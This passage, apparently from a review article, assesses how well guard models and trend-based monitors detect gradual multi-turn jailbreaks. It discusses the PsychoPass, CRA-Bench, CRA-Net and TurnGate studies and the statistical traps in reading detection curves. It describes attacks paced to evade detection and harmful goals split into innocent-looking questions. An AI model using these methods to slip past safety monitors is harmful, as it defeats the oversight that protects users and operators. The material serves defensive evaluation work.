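Jin didn't run a shuffled-order test, but the average margins can illustrate one. The five attack averages have a slope of 0.14 in their original order and −0.04 in the order 1.23, 1.51, 0.94, 1.34, 1.10, so the trend rules would no longer fire after this shuffle. The single-turn rule would still flag the conversation, because the individual margins are the same.

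The closest thing to such a test is a set of 43 attacks that GLM-5.3 wrote with instructions to pace the escalation to avoid detection. In some, the risk rises and falls instead of climbing steadily. The gateway caught 42, missing only one whose final request never exceeded the alarm level. Jin takes this as evidence that an attack's score depends on its content, not its pacing. That is reassuring for an operator, but it suggests that the gateway depends mainly on the level of risk.

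Jin replayed four human-written Crescendo attacks from PyRIT, an open-source tool for testing AI systems. The single-turn check flagged all four on turn 1, with margins from 1.15 to 1.40, so the trend rules added nothing. This evidence is limited because the same check also flagged most innocent conversations, and the lowest of the four opening margins would not have triggered the recalibrated threshold of 1.2.

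The innocent conversations were also flat on average, so the test provides little evidence about innocent users whose questions deepen. In a separate test of 30 legitimate questions about defensive security, the gateway initially sent nine to the decoy model. Additional training lowered this to one. A security engineer who asks increasingly technical questions could produce both the rising slope and the high final margin that the trend rules check for.

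### PsychoPass: predicting which attacks succeed

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, tested whether the shape of a conversation gives early warning of a successful attack. All 7,525 of their conversations are Crescendo attacks, and the classifier has to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. An AUROC in this study is therefore the chance that a successful attack scores higher than a failed one. It does not measure how well the method separates attackers from ordinary users.

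PyRIT ran the attacks automatically against four target models. Each attack ended when a judge model rated a reply as a success, or after eight turns. The attacks succeeded in 69.6% of the runs.

The researchers converted each message and reply into a vector $v_i$, which turns a conversation into a path through a space of meanings. They did this once with word counts and once with a language model. Some of their features measure the size and direction of the path:

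$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \lVert v_{i+1}-v_i \rVert, \qquad D = \lVert v_N - v_1 \rVert, \qquad \eta = \frac{D}{L}$$

$L$ is the total distance travelled over $N$ messages and replies, and $D$ is the distance between the first and the last. The ratio $\eta = D/L$ is close to 1 if the conversation moves in a straight line and close to 0 if it wanders. Other features depend on the order of events, such as the longest unbroken decline in one coordinate of the vectors. The researchers calculated the features for the full conversation, the user's messages and the target's replies, and trained two simple classifiers on them.

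#### Length explains most of the result

The AUROC on complete conversations was 0.991, but nearly all of that came from conversation length. Successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks continued to the eight-turn limit. Removing the number of turns from the features made almost no difference, because the path length $L$ grows with every message and gave the classifier the same information.

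A live monitor can't use this difference, because at turn 3 it can't determine whether the attack is about to succeed or will run for another five turns.

To remove the effect, Ozmen and Majumdar dropped conversations shorter than six turns and kept only the first six turns of the rest. This left 2,926 conversations, and the attack succeeded in 21.9% of them. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the classifier and the type of vector. Recall was 66 to 69%, but only 29 to 32% of the attacks predicted to succeed did.

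They estimate how much of the original result came from length by converting each AUROC to a distance $d'$ between the two groups. The conversion assumes that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.991 gives a distance of 3.35, and one of 0.70 gives 0.74. If length and shape are independent within each group, their squared distances add up, so length accounts for

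$$1 - \frac{0.74^2}{3.35^2} \approx 95\%$$

of the squared distance. This is only a rough estimate, because the two AUROCs come from different sets of conversations. The six-turn test leaves out every attack that succeeded sooner. It includes about 640 of the roughly 5,240 successes, or 12%, and these are the slow ones.

#### What remains in the early turns

The researchers next removed turns from the end of the six-turn conversations and retrained the classifier each time. With word-count vectors, the AUROC was 0.70 for six turns, 0.67 for five, about 0.65 for four and 0.61 for two. The early turns therefore contain some information about the outcome, although 0.61 is not far above guessing.

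For comparison, Ozmen and Majumdar ran Llama Guard 4 on the same shortened conversations, and with four turns its AUROC was 0.49. They present this as a weakness of guards that judge content. But the test measures how well scores separate successful attacks from failed ones, while a guard is meant to detect attacks whether or not they succeed. A guard that recognised every conversation as an attack would give successes and failures equally high scores, so its AUROC would also be about 0.5. The geometric classifier had the further advantage of training on attacks from the same collection.

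The result also doesn't show that the classifier detects rising harm. Its features describe how the text moves, and the researchers interpret a long decline in one coordinate as the target gradually giving in. But if some of the four targets comply more readily than others, the classifier could predict success by recognising a target's style in its first replies. If some harmful goals are easier to achieve than others, it could also predict success from the subject of the conversation, which affects the path from the start. Testing on a target and a set of goals that were absent from training would help rule out these simpler explanations.

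Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting such results both with and without equal lengths, and treating the gap as a measure of the problem. Here, the gap is between a nearly perfect classifier and a weak one.

### Innocent twins of equal length

In their study of conversational risk accumulation, Mishra and colleagues controlled for length by giving all 1,200 conversations in their benchmark, CRA-Bench, eight user turns. Half are attacks, and the other half are innocent counterparts on similar subjects. Counting turns gives an AUROC of 0.5 on this benchmark, whereas it had separated the two groups perfectly on CoSafe.

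They tested a fixed formula with three parts. The first measures how far the conversation has drifted from its opening, and the second measures how much sensitive information the replies have disclosed. The third is the slope of the refusal rate over recent turns, since refusals should become less frequent as the user wears the target down.

The formula's AUROC was only 0.60. At a threshold chosen to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged 67% of the innocent twins. Removing the refusal trend left the AUROC unchanged. But on a later version of the benchmark, which has five kinds of attack and more varied wording, the formula did best when the refusal trend had 95% of the weight. The AUROC was then 0.78, compared with 0.52 for the original weights.

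It is unclear what that trend measures, though, because a list of keywords identifies the refusals, and its labels agreed with Llama Guard 3's on only 11.5% of 200 turns.

The overall AUROC also hides large differences between attack types. The AUROC was 1.00 for attacks that wear down refusals and 0.99 for forbidden requests split into pieces, but 0.16 for attacks that collect personal details. In this last group, the innocent twins ask about historical figures such as Marie Curie. The software recognises their names more often than those of the fictional people in the attacks, so it scores the innocent conversations higher. The twins were therefore not a fair comparison, even though they were equal in length to the attacks and covered similar subjects.

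#### A trained network has the same template problem

Mishra and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network, CRA-Net, on the three signals and several other features of each turn. Its AUROC on the original benchmark was 0.993. They then had GPT-4o-mini reword the templates behind the conversations, and the AUROC fell to 0.829.

A version trained to ignore differences between attack types scored 0.919 with either wording. But neither version worked reliably on new types of attack. When the researchers left split requests out of the original training data, the standard network's AUROC on them was 0.447. For attacks that collect personal details, it was 0, so every innocent twin scored higher than every attack. As with LightGBM on the templated conversations, much of the apparent accuracy came from learning how the researchers had built the attacks.

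The network did better on human-written attacks than these failures might suggest. The researchers compared 750 gradual attacks from CoSafe with 222 ordinary chats, each with three user turns.

| Detector | AUROC, synthetic attacks | AUROC, human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B version | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B version | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| CRA-Net, standard version | 0.829 | 0.919 |

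The synthetic figures for the two guards come from the five-type benchmark, and CRA-Net's synthetic figure comes from the reworded three-type benchmark. CRA-Net's ranking carried over to the human-written attacks better than its threshold did. At the threshold chosen on synthetic data, it caught only 21% of the human-written attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.8%.

The attacks and the ordinary chats come from different collections, so differences in subject or style could make them easy to separate. The paper also lists a 100% false positive rate for Qwen3Guard at 90% recall on this test. That is impossible with an AUROC of 0.997, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

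### Off-the-shelf guards and trend detectors

The table shows which controls each of the four studies ran.

| Study | Endpoint alone | Climb without endpoint | Shuffled order | Innocent conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majhi and colleagues | Not reported | Yes, from the alarm turns | No | None |
| Jin | Not reported | Yes, from the alarm turns | No | Flat on average |
| Ozmen and Majumdar | No | Yes, with one to four turns removed | No | None |
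| Mishra and colleagues | No | Alarm turns only | No | Equal length, designed not to escalate |

None of these four studies shuffled the messages, compared a full climb with its endpoint alone, or used innocent conversations that deepen.

An off-the-shelf guard that scores each message alone can't respond to the climb, so an early alarm means only that an early message looked harmful or resembled its training data. Guards that read the whole conversation could use the climb, but the four studies don't show that they do. Qwen3Guard's high AUROC on complete transcripts could come entirely from the last message. The language models that Albrethsen and colleagues tested did no better with a full conversation than with its last five turns. This suggests that they make little use of a long history, but five turns are enough to include most of a short climb.

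Detectors built to use a trend have somewhat better support. In Jin's first test, the attacks' margins rose about 13 times as fast as those of the innocent conversations, so the slope contains information. No result yet shows that using the slope improves on a well-chosen threshold for the level of risk. A tester could check this by tuning one rule with the slope and one without it to the same false positive rate, then comparing their recall and the turns at which they raise an alarm on new conversations.

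SpecGuard's comparison of same-turn rules with its full rule set comes closest so far to testing whether detectors respond to the climb. However, the rules that link turns match particular sequences of events, which can occur without any gradual rise in harm.

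## Why is the detection curve S-shaped, and what does it hide?

A detection curve plots the share of attacks that a guard flags against turn number or explicitness. In a gradual escalation attack, the curve can easily look like a stretched S. The guard flags almost no attacks on the harmless opening turns, many more in the gray zone, and nearly all by the endpoint. This shape can come from the scale of the scores, from averaging over many conversations, or from the way the tester wrote the attacks, even if the guard has no skill at early detection. The curve alone therefore doesn't show that the guard recognises an attack at a certain turn and catches it reliably from then on.

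The vertical axis of a detection curve can be per-turn or cumulative. A per-turn curve shows the share of conversations that the guard flags at turn $t$, while a cumulative curve shows the share it has flagged at least once by turn $t$.

### The logistic curve

The usual formula for an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, is the logistic function:

$$P(x) = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma-\lambda}{1+e^{-\beta(x-\alpha)}}$$

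Here $x$ is the turn number or the explicitness, and $P(x)$ is the share of attacks flagged. The curve starts near the lower limit $\gamma$ and ends near the upper limit $1-\lambda$. It is halfway between them at the midpoint $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply it rises. With a lower limit of 2%, an upper limit of 94%, a midpoint at turn 4 and a slope of 1.5, the share flagged is 3, 6, 19, 48, 77, 90 and 93% over turns 1 to 7.

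The usual interpretation of these four numbers comes from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. An experimenter shows someone lights of varying strength and plots how often the person reports seeing one. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a study of eyesight, uses the same formula. Its midpoint and slope describe the eye. Its $\gamma$ is the false positive rate, the share of "seen" answers when there is no light, and its $\lambda$ is the lapse rate, the share of strong lights that people still fail to report.

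For a guard, the lower limit would be the flag rate on harmless messages, and $\lambda$ would be the share of plainly harmful requests that it misses. The midpoint and slope are harder to apply to a guard because turn number does not consistently measure how explicit a message is. An experimenter sets the strength of a light on a physical scale, but turn 4 of one attack may be as explicit as turn 2 of another.

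No published study appears to have fitted this curve to guard scores by turn or by level of harm. In the nearest case, *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) measured how often language models detected false claims about COVID-19 as the writer disguised more of the words. They fitted a curve with only two parameters, a midpoint and a slope, and it closely matched GPT-4o-mini's results for six of the seven kinds of disguise.

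In the seventh result, the model still flagged over 80% of the claims at level 5, the strongest disguise, so detection never fell to half in the study. The fitting program nevertheless returned a midpoint of exactly 6.0, but that number doesn't measure where detection would reach half. The curve fitted worse than a flat line at the average ($R^2$ = −0.24). A separate rank test found that detection did decline as the disguise increased.

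Even a good sigmoid fit doesn't show how a detector works, because three different assumptions lead to the same shape. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, notes that psychologists usually explain S-shaped responses by noise in the internal signal or by evidence that builds up over time. Zhang instead derives the shape from the assumption that telling similar cases apart takes effort.

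### Even steps of evidence on an uneven scale

Suppose a guard's evidence of harm grows by the same amount on every turn. The log-odds of harm rise from −4 to 4 in steps of 2:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Score | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Rise in score | – | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

Each step multiplies the odds of harm by about 7.4, but the score rises almost four times as much between turns 2 and 3 as between turns 1 and 2. This is because the same multiplication of the odds changes the score less near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. On a log-odds axis, the same five points lie on a straight line.

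The flat start can therefore contain as much evidence as the steep middle. An operator who dismisses a rise from 0.02 to 0.12 as noise may be ignoring a useful early sign, if innocent conversations don't show the same rise.

The share of attacks flagged follows a similar curve for a related reason. Suppose the average log-odds score of the attacks at turn $t$ is $a + bt$, and individual attacks vary around that average with a spread $s$. The guard flags every score above the threshold $\theta$, also in log-odds. If the variation follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal one, the per-turn curve is

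$$P(\text{flag at turn } t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bt-\theta)/s}}$$

The detection curve's midpoint is $(\theta - a)/b$ and its slope is $b/s$. The operator chooses $\theta$, the attacker's pace affects $b$, and the variety of attacks in the test affects $s$. All three can change the curve while the guard stays the same.

### Sudden switches that average into a smooth rise

Now suppose the guard switches from no alarm to an alarm in a single turn in each of 100 attacks. The turn at which it switches varies between attacks.

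| | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Turn 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged for the first time | 10 | 25 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Attacks flagged so far | 10% | 35% | 65% | 90% | 100% |

The bottom row is a smooth S, although no single conversation changed gradually. The curve's slope depends only on how much the alarm turn varies between conversations.

Average learning curves in psychology can also hide sudden changes in individuals. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who each jumped from guessing to near-perfect answers at a different moment. The average rose gradually, although no individual learner did. The paper cites psychologist William Estes's warning that an average curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. Averages can mislead in real data too. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual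 learning curves*, analysed 25,280 individual learning curves from four mental exercises. A model made of several joined pieces fitted these curves better than the single smooth law that psychologists see in averages.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect abrupt changes in single runs. In the study, an automated attacker tried to make a model reveal three secrets in its instructions. The attacker sent ten prompts per round and revised them after seeing the replies. Each reply received a leak score between 0 and 1.

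Five defences that relied on the model to protect itself broke at rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277. In each case, the highest leak score stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or more within one round. The average of the five scores would instead climb in steps over nearly 240 rounds.

These scores measure leaks rather than detection, and each round is a batch of separate attacks, not a turn in one conversation. The scoring also makes jumps more likely, because each secret adds 0.30 and a single reply containing all three scores at least 0.90. In shorter tests of 25 rounds, the highest scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.7, so partial leaks also occur. The study shows that leak scores can rise abruptly within a run, but it doesn't establish how guard scores behave.

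#### Lining up the conversations on the switch

Smith and Ell recommend a plot that can reveal sudden changes. They set time zero at the moment each learner reaches a fixed standard, then average the results before and after it. In their simulation, this plot showed a jump that the ordinary average had hidden. A tester can do the same with guard scores by lining up conversations at the turn that triggered the alarm.

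But this aligned plot can show a jump even when the scores contain no information. Suppose a guard gives every turn a random score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and raises an alarm at the first score above 0.7. Every score before the alarm is then 0.7 or lower, so these scores average 0.35. The score at the alarm averages 0.85, so the plot shows a jump of 0.5.

The turns after the alarm help to distinguish a real switch from random scores. Random scores fall back to an average of 0.5 on the next turn, while a real switch lasts. Smith and Ell also simulated learners with known abilities to check how much of a jump comes from the method. People in their experiments improved by about 41 percentage points at the switch, and almost none of that was an artefact. A tester could run a similar check by shuffling each conversation's scores and repeating the alignment.

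### Attacks written to climb

When a tester makes each turn more explicit than the last, that choice determines much of the curve's shape, because explicitness rises with turn number. Karne found that Llama Guard 3 flags far more requests in blunt wording than in indirect wording. If a script moved from indirect to blunt wording over three turns, the guard would appear to improve greatly as the conversation went on, even though it judged each message separately.

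The high plateau also comes from how the attacks are scripted. If every script ends with a plain harmful request, any guard that recognises such requests will reach a high level of detection at the last turn. Majhi and colleagues' templated attacks ended this way, and their support vector machine raised most of its alarms only at the last turn.

The midpoint also depends on the length of the script. If a tester stretches a five-turn script to ten turns, with two messages at each level of explicitness, a message-by-message guard reaches the midpoint at roughly twice the turn number. This doesn't mean detection is slower, because the guard still reaches the midpoint at about the same level of explicitness.

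A better design varies the pace, so that some attacks become explicit at turn 3 and others at turn 8. A statistical model can then estimate the two influences separately:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = c_0 + c_1 \cdot \text{turn} + c_2 \cdot \text{explicitness}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the guard flags the message. If $c_1$ is close to zero, the guard flags later turns more often only because they are more explicit. When every script adds exactly one level per turn, turn number and explicitness rise together, and no calculation can separate their effects.

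*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a more flexible model of this kind to study when AI agents end a task. It gives each step its own constant instead of assuming a steady effect of time. This is also safer for detection, since there is no reason each extra turn should have the same effect.

### Overconfident scores

A guard is well calibrated if its scores match the facts, so that about 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 really are harmful. An overconfident guard gives scores too close to 0 or 1. Researchers measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the predictions into groups $B_m$ by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more:

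$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 public data sets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90 to 100% confidence. WildGuard had the best average calibration on prompts, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was still 14.4%. Its ECE rose to 34.9% on a set of jailbreak prompts, even though it classified them well, with an F1 of 92.8%. Those guards date from 2024 or earlier, but *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a similar problem in the newer Qwen3Guard, which ranks harmful content well but makes many wrong predictions at over 90% confidence.

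Overconfidence steepens a curve of average scores. In the table, the second guard has the same evidence as the first but multiplies its log-odds by three:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated score | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Overconfident score | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

Both guards rank the five turns in the same order, and with a threshold of 0.5 they flag the same ones, even though the first row looks like growing suspicion and the second like sudden recognition. With a threshold of 0.8, the overconfident guard raises the alarm at turn 4 and the well-calibrated one at turn 5, entirely because the overconfident guard's scores are exaggerated.

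Dividing the second guard's log-odds by three would give the first guard's scores. This correction is called temperature scaling, and *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that it improved the calibration of guards such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) applied it to six general-purpose models acting as content moderators, all of which were overconfident. It cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any of their decisions.

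*From Detection to Decision* (2026) reports that the attacks missed by one version of the detector Prompt Guard 2 had an average score of only 0.0107. Temperature scaling made these scores less extreme, but it recovered none of the attacks at a threshold of 0.5. When a score curve stays flat near zero, rescaling can show whether it contains a steady rise too small to see, but it can't add evidence that the detector didn't pick up.

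Some detectors also give too few distinct scores for a smooth curve to mean much. *ConformalGuard* (2026) found that language models used as classifiers without special training may give only a handful. The average score over many conversations can still follow a smooth S, because more and more conversations move from one fixed score to the next.

### What the midpoint, slope and plateau do not measure

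The midpoint of a detection curve is close to the median alarm turn only if the curve is cumulative and rises from zero to 100%. If a guard eventually flags 60% of the attacks, the midpoint is the turn by which it has flagged only 30%. The midpoint can also be far from any typical alarm turn. If half the alarms come at turn 2 and half at turn 8, a fitted curve will put the midpoint around turn 5, where the guard raised no alarms.

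An alternative is the restricted mean survival time, which is the average number of turns until the alarm, counting unflagged attacks as lasting to the end of the test. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* uses this measure. If a guard flags 60 of 100 attacks at turn 3 and misses the rest in an eight-turn test, the measure is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 8 = 5$ turns. The midpoint would be about turn 3 because it ignores the misses.

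The slope of the detection curve depends on the attacks as well as the guard. It rises when the attacker escalates faster or when the attacks resemble one another, so a steep slope is easy to mistake for a sensitive guard. Even with the same guard, a tester who generates every attack from one template will tend to get a steeper curve than one who collects attacks from many people.

Sensitivity in the useful sense is the ability to tell attacks from innocent conversations, and no curve of attacks alone can show it. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates this ability from a general readiness to refuse. It measures the ability by $d'$, the distance between two groups that Ozmen and Majumdar calculated from the AUROC. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $FA$ is the share of harmless ones, the same function $\Phi^{-1}$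 gives

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA)$$

A model that refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often has a $d'$ of zero, however often it refuses.

Applying the formula to flags in Hu's results shows how much this matters:

| Model used as moderator | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 85% | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46% | 10% | 1.2 |

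Llama flagged twice as many harmful items, so it would look far better on a plot of harmful items alone. But it was much worse at distinguishing harmful items from harmless ones.

The same comparison shows when a high plateau does not mean that a classifier can tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. The classifier in Qiu and Li's multi-turn test flagged every conversation, harmful or harmless, so its detection curve would have reached 100%. Its accuracy was 63.39%, the share of harmful conversations in the data.

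Even a plateau with few false alarms may offer little protection. It often comes from detecting explicit requests near the endpoint, many of which the target would refuse anyway. If the target already gave the harmful material in an earlier reply, an alarm at the endpoint comes too late to withhold it.

### Curves that can only rise

A cumulative curve can't fall, because a conversation stays in the count once the guard has flagged it, even if the guard classifies every later turn as safe. A detector with a fixed 20% chance of an alarm on each turn, whatever the user writes, would flag 20, 36, 49, 59 and 67% of conversations by turns 1 to 5 and 89% by turn 10, and its curve would be the same for innocent conversations as for attacks.

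That curve rises fastest at the start and then levels off. Corll cites an earlier finding that the success of repeated jailbreak attempts follows such a curve, $A - Be^{-ck}$ after $k$ attempts. The finding concerns attackers, not guards, but it gives testers a serious alternative to the sigmoid. A steady chance of detection per turn can produce this curve without a sudden change at any particular turn.

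To see whether alarms really become more likely, a tester can calculate the hazard, the chance of a first alarm at turn $t$ among conversations without an earlier one. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses it to study when models abandon a correct answer under pressure:

$$h(t) = \Pr(T = t \mid T \ge t)$$

Here $T$ is the alarm turn. For the 100 attacks that switched abruptly, the hazard at turns 3 to 7 is 10, 28, 46, 71 and 100%, while for the random detector it stays at 20%. A rising hazard doesn't show that the guard uses the conversation's history, because messages that grow more explicit would produce the same rise.

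### Conversations that end early

Per-turn curves have a different problem, since the conversations at turn 8 may not be the same ones as at turn 1. Suppose a test has 60 subtle attacks and 40 blunt ones. On every turn, the guard flags 10% of the subtle attacks and 80% of the blunt ones, so it flags 38% overall on each of the first three turns. The subtle attacks then succeed and end, while the target refuses the blunt ones and the attackers keep trying. From turn 4 on, the guard flags 80% of the remaining conversations. The detection rate more than doubles in one turn, although the guard's response to each kind of attack hasn't changed.

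Real tests can have this pattern. In Ozmen and Majumdar's collection, successful attacks ended much sooner than failed ones. Attackers can also drop out for reasons unrelated to the defence. In *ADVERSA* (2026), the model that wrote the attacks sometimes refused, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was not attacked on 3 of its 10 possible turns and may have looked more resistant than it was.

Medical researchers handle patients who leave a study with the Kaplan–Meier method. At each turn it multiplies the share of conversations that have stayed free of the event by the share of those still running that get past that turn. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses it to plot when models give their first unsafe reply. Applied to alarms, it estimates the share of attacks still unflagged after turn $t$ as

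$$U_t = \Bigl(1-\frac{f_1}{r_1}\Bigr)\Bigl(1-\frac{f_2}{r_2}\Bigr)\cdots\Bigl(1-\frac{f_t}{r_t}\Bigr)$$

Here $f_k$ is the number of first alarms at turn $k$, and $r_k$ is the number of unflagged conversations still running just before that turn. A conversation that ends without an alarm doesn't count towards $r_k$ on later turns.

This assumes that the conversations that ended would have had the same chance of a later alarm as those that continued. That is reasonable if the recording simply stopped, but wrong if the attack ended because the attacker got what they wanted, since the guard has no later turn in which to catch it. The tester should count such an attack as a miss and keep it in the denominator.

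### Four parameters and five points

Many test conversations last about five turns, and a logistic curve has four parameters. Fitting the curve to five turn averages leaves only one degree of freedom for detecting a bad fit, so the curve will usually pass close to the points whether or not a sigmoid is the right description.

The upper limit causes the most trouble. In the table, both curves start from zero, but curve A approaches 100%, with a midpoint at turn 5 and a slope of 1, while curve B approaches 75%, with a midpoint at turn 4.5 and a slope of 1.12.

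| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 95.3% |
| Curve B | 1.5% | 4.3% | 11.8% | 27.3% | 47.7% | 73.5% |

Over five turns, the curves never differ by more than 2.3 percentage points. The margin of error at turn 5 is about ten points either way, so 100 attacks are too few to distinguish them. But by turn 8, one curve implies that the guard misses about 5% of the attacks and the other about 26%.

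Psychophysicists have several ways to deal with this, though each adds an assumption. *Bilateral human laryngeal motor cortex in perceptual decision of lexical tone* estimated the upper and lower limits from averaged data, then held them fixed when fitting smaller sets. The eyesight study capped the lapse rate at 1%. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* allowed up to 10%, citing evidence that letting the lapse rate vary reduces the bias from occasional slips. If the guard misses some plain requests, a tester who fixes the upper limit at 100% will usually estimate a later midpoint or a gentler slope.

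The misses at the last turn aren't necessarily lapses, either. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* points out that errors on the easiest cases in a test can also mean that the test didn't include easy enough ones. If a guard flags 90% of the endpoints, it might flag 99% of plainer requests. The tester needs several levels beyond the steep part of the curve before calling the top a plateau.

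### Moving the curve by moving the threshold

The midpoint of the per-turn curve is $(\theta-a)/b$, so lowering the threshold moves the whole curve to the left. If the log-odds rise by 2 per turn, lowering the threshold from a score of 0.88 to 0.50 moves the midpoint one turn earlier, and lowering it to 0.12 moves it another turn earlier. A company could therefore report that its update detects attacks two turns sooner when it has only lowered the threshold.

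The false positive rate would reveal the change, because the lower threshold also flags more innocent messages. Rewording a model's instructions can have a similar effect, even if the model doesn't use an explicit threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* found that instructions mainly change how readily a model refuses in general. Two detection curves are therefore comparable only at the same false positive rate, and a guard's rate needs to be measured again when its instructions change.

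### When a sigmoid is a fair summary

A fitted sigmoid makes most sense when the horizontal axis is a measured property of the messages and the same requests appear at every level. Karne's ladders nearly meet these conditions, but three levels are too few for a curve. The scale should also be independent of the guard. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, show how this can work in tests of ability. They wrote rubrics that rate a task's demands from 0 to 5 and above, then plotted each AI system's success against the rating. A similar rubric for explicitness would let testers combine results from attacks that escalate at different speeds.

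The levels should cover both flat ends of the curve, and single conversations should have roughly the same shape as the average. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) compares how people and image classifiers judge pictures that can look like a duck or a rabbit. It avoids part of the averaging problem by fitting a separate curve for each real or simulated participant, then averaging the midpoints and slopes. It also reports how well each curve fits. With guards, one conversation rarely has enough turns to fit a curve, but a tester can replay variants of the same attack or fit each type of attack separately.

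Four additions to the plot would prevent most of the misreadings:

- The alarm turn of every conversation, drawn as a dot, with the attacks that the guard never flagged in a row of their own. Clusters, sudden switches and misses are then visible.
- The turn at which the target first gave harmful material, if it did. An alarm at turn 5 is worth much more if the harmful reply would have come at turn 6 than if it came at turn 3.
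- The same curve for innocent conversations of similar length and subject that also become more detailed.
- At least two rival fits, such as a constant chance per turn and a single step, with a comparison on conversations that the tester didn't use for fitting.

An experiment in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* shows that a curve for harmful prompts alone can hide how well a model separates them from harmless ones. The researchers pushed a model's internal activations towards refusal with increasing strength. Refusals of harmful prompts rose and levelled off, but refusals of harmless prompts rose too. The gap between the two curves was widest at medium strength and then closed, so medium strength separated the two kinds of prompt best, even though it did not produce the most refusals.

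Comparisons between guards also need identical conversations. An attacker who adapts to each refusal will write different messages to different systems, and those differences will also affect when each guard first raises an alarm. *AERIC* (2026) avoids this by recording the target model's replies once, without stopping them, and replaying them to every guard. Any difference in when the guards first raise an alarm then comes from the guards and their thresholds.

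## Is the alarm early enough, and how many innocent conversations does it stop?

An alarm is early enough if the operator can still withhold the first reply that gives usable help with the harmful aim. In the bank conversation, an alarm at the endpoint would be in time if the target model had given only general answers until then, but not if it had already explained which check to exploit and how.

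Some common measures of earliness ignore this deadline. Hu and colleagues prefer an accurate detector whose first alarm comes as soon as possible, so an alarm at turn 2 counts as better than one at turn 4, even if the first harmful reply would have come at turn 6. *HRGuard* (2026), a study of a safeguard against manipulation in personal relationships, averages the alarm turn over flagged conversations only. Missing attacks that would have been caught late can improve that average, so readers also need the share of conversations flagged, which the study reports.

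Researchers also disagree about what counts as usable help. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts any meaningful partial step, such as an operational detail or a fragment of code, even if the same reply includes a warning. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, set the threshold later, at the turn when the user has learned enough in total to carry out the harmful aim.

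### TurnGate and the harm-enabling turn

Shen and colleagues call this the harm-enabling turn. If $x_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, including the reply that the target is about to give, and $g$ is the harmful goal, the harm-enabling turn is

$$t^* = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}$$

$\mathrm{Suff}$ equals 1 if a capable person could achieve $g$ with the information in $x_t$, and 0 otherwise. If $\mathrm{Suff}$ never equals 1, $t^*$ is infinite, as it is for every innocent conversation.

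The definition includes the reply because the same question can get a harmless answer or a dangerous one. The team's guard model, TurnGate, therefore waits for the target's full reply, reads it with the rest of the conversation, and then passes or blocks the reply. The drawback is that the user can't start reading while the target is still writing.

To train TurnGate, the team needed conversations with a known harm-enabling turn. They used an automated attacker that splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions, tries several routes, and backs up when the target refuses. After each reply, a judge model decided whether the conversation contained enough information to achieve the goal. If it did, the search stopped and the program recorded that turn as $t^*$. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rechecked the labels, and the team verified that the information was still insufficient one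 turn earlier.

The attacks cover 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity. For comparison, the same program pursued 400 harmless goals that use similar technical vocabulary. Each goal had 20 conversations, for a total of 8,000 attacks and 8,000 innocent conversations. The team kept all conversations about a goal in the same part of the data, so the goals in the test were new to TurnGate.

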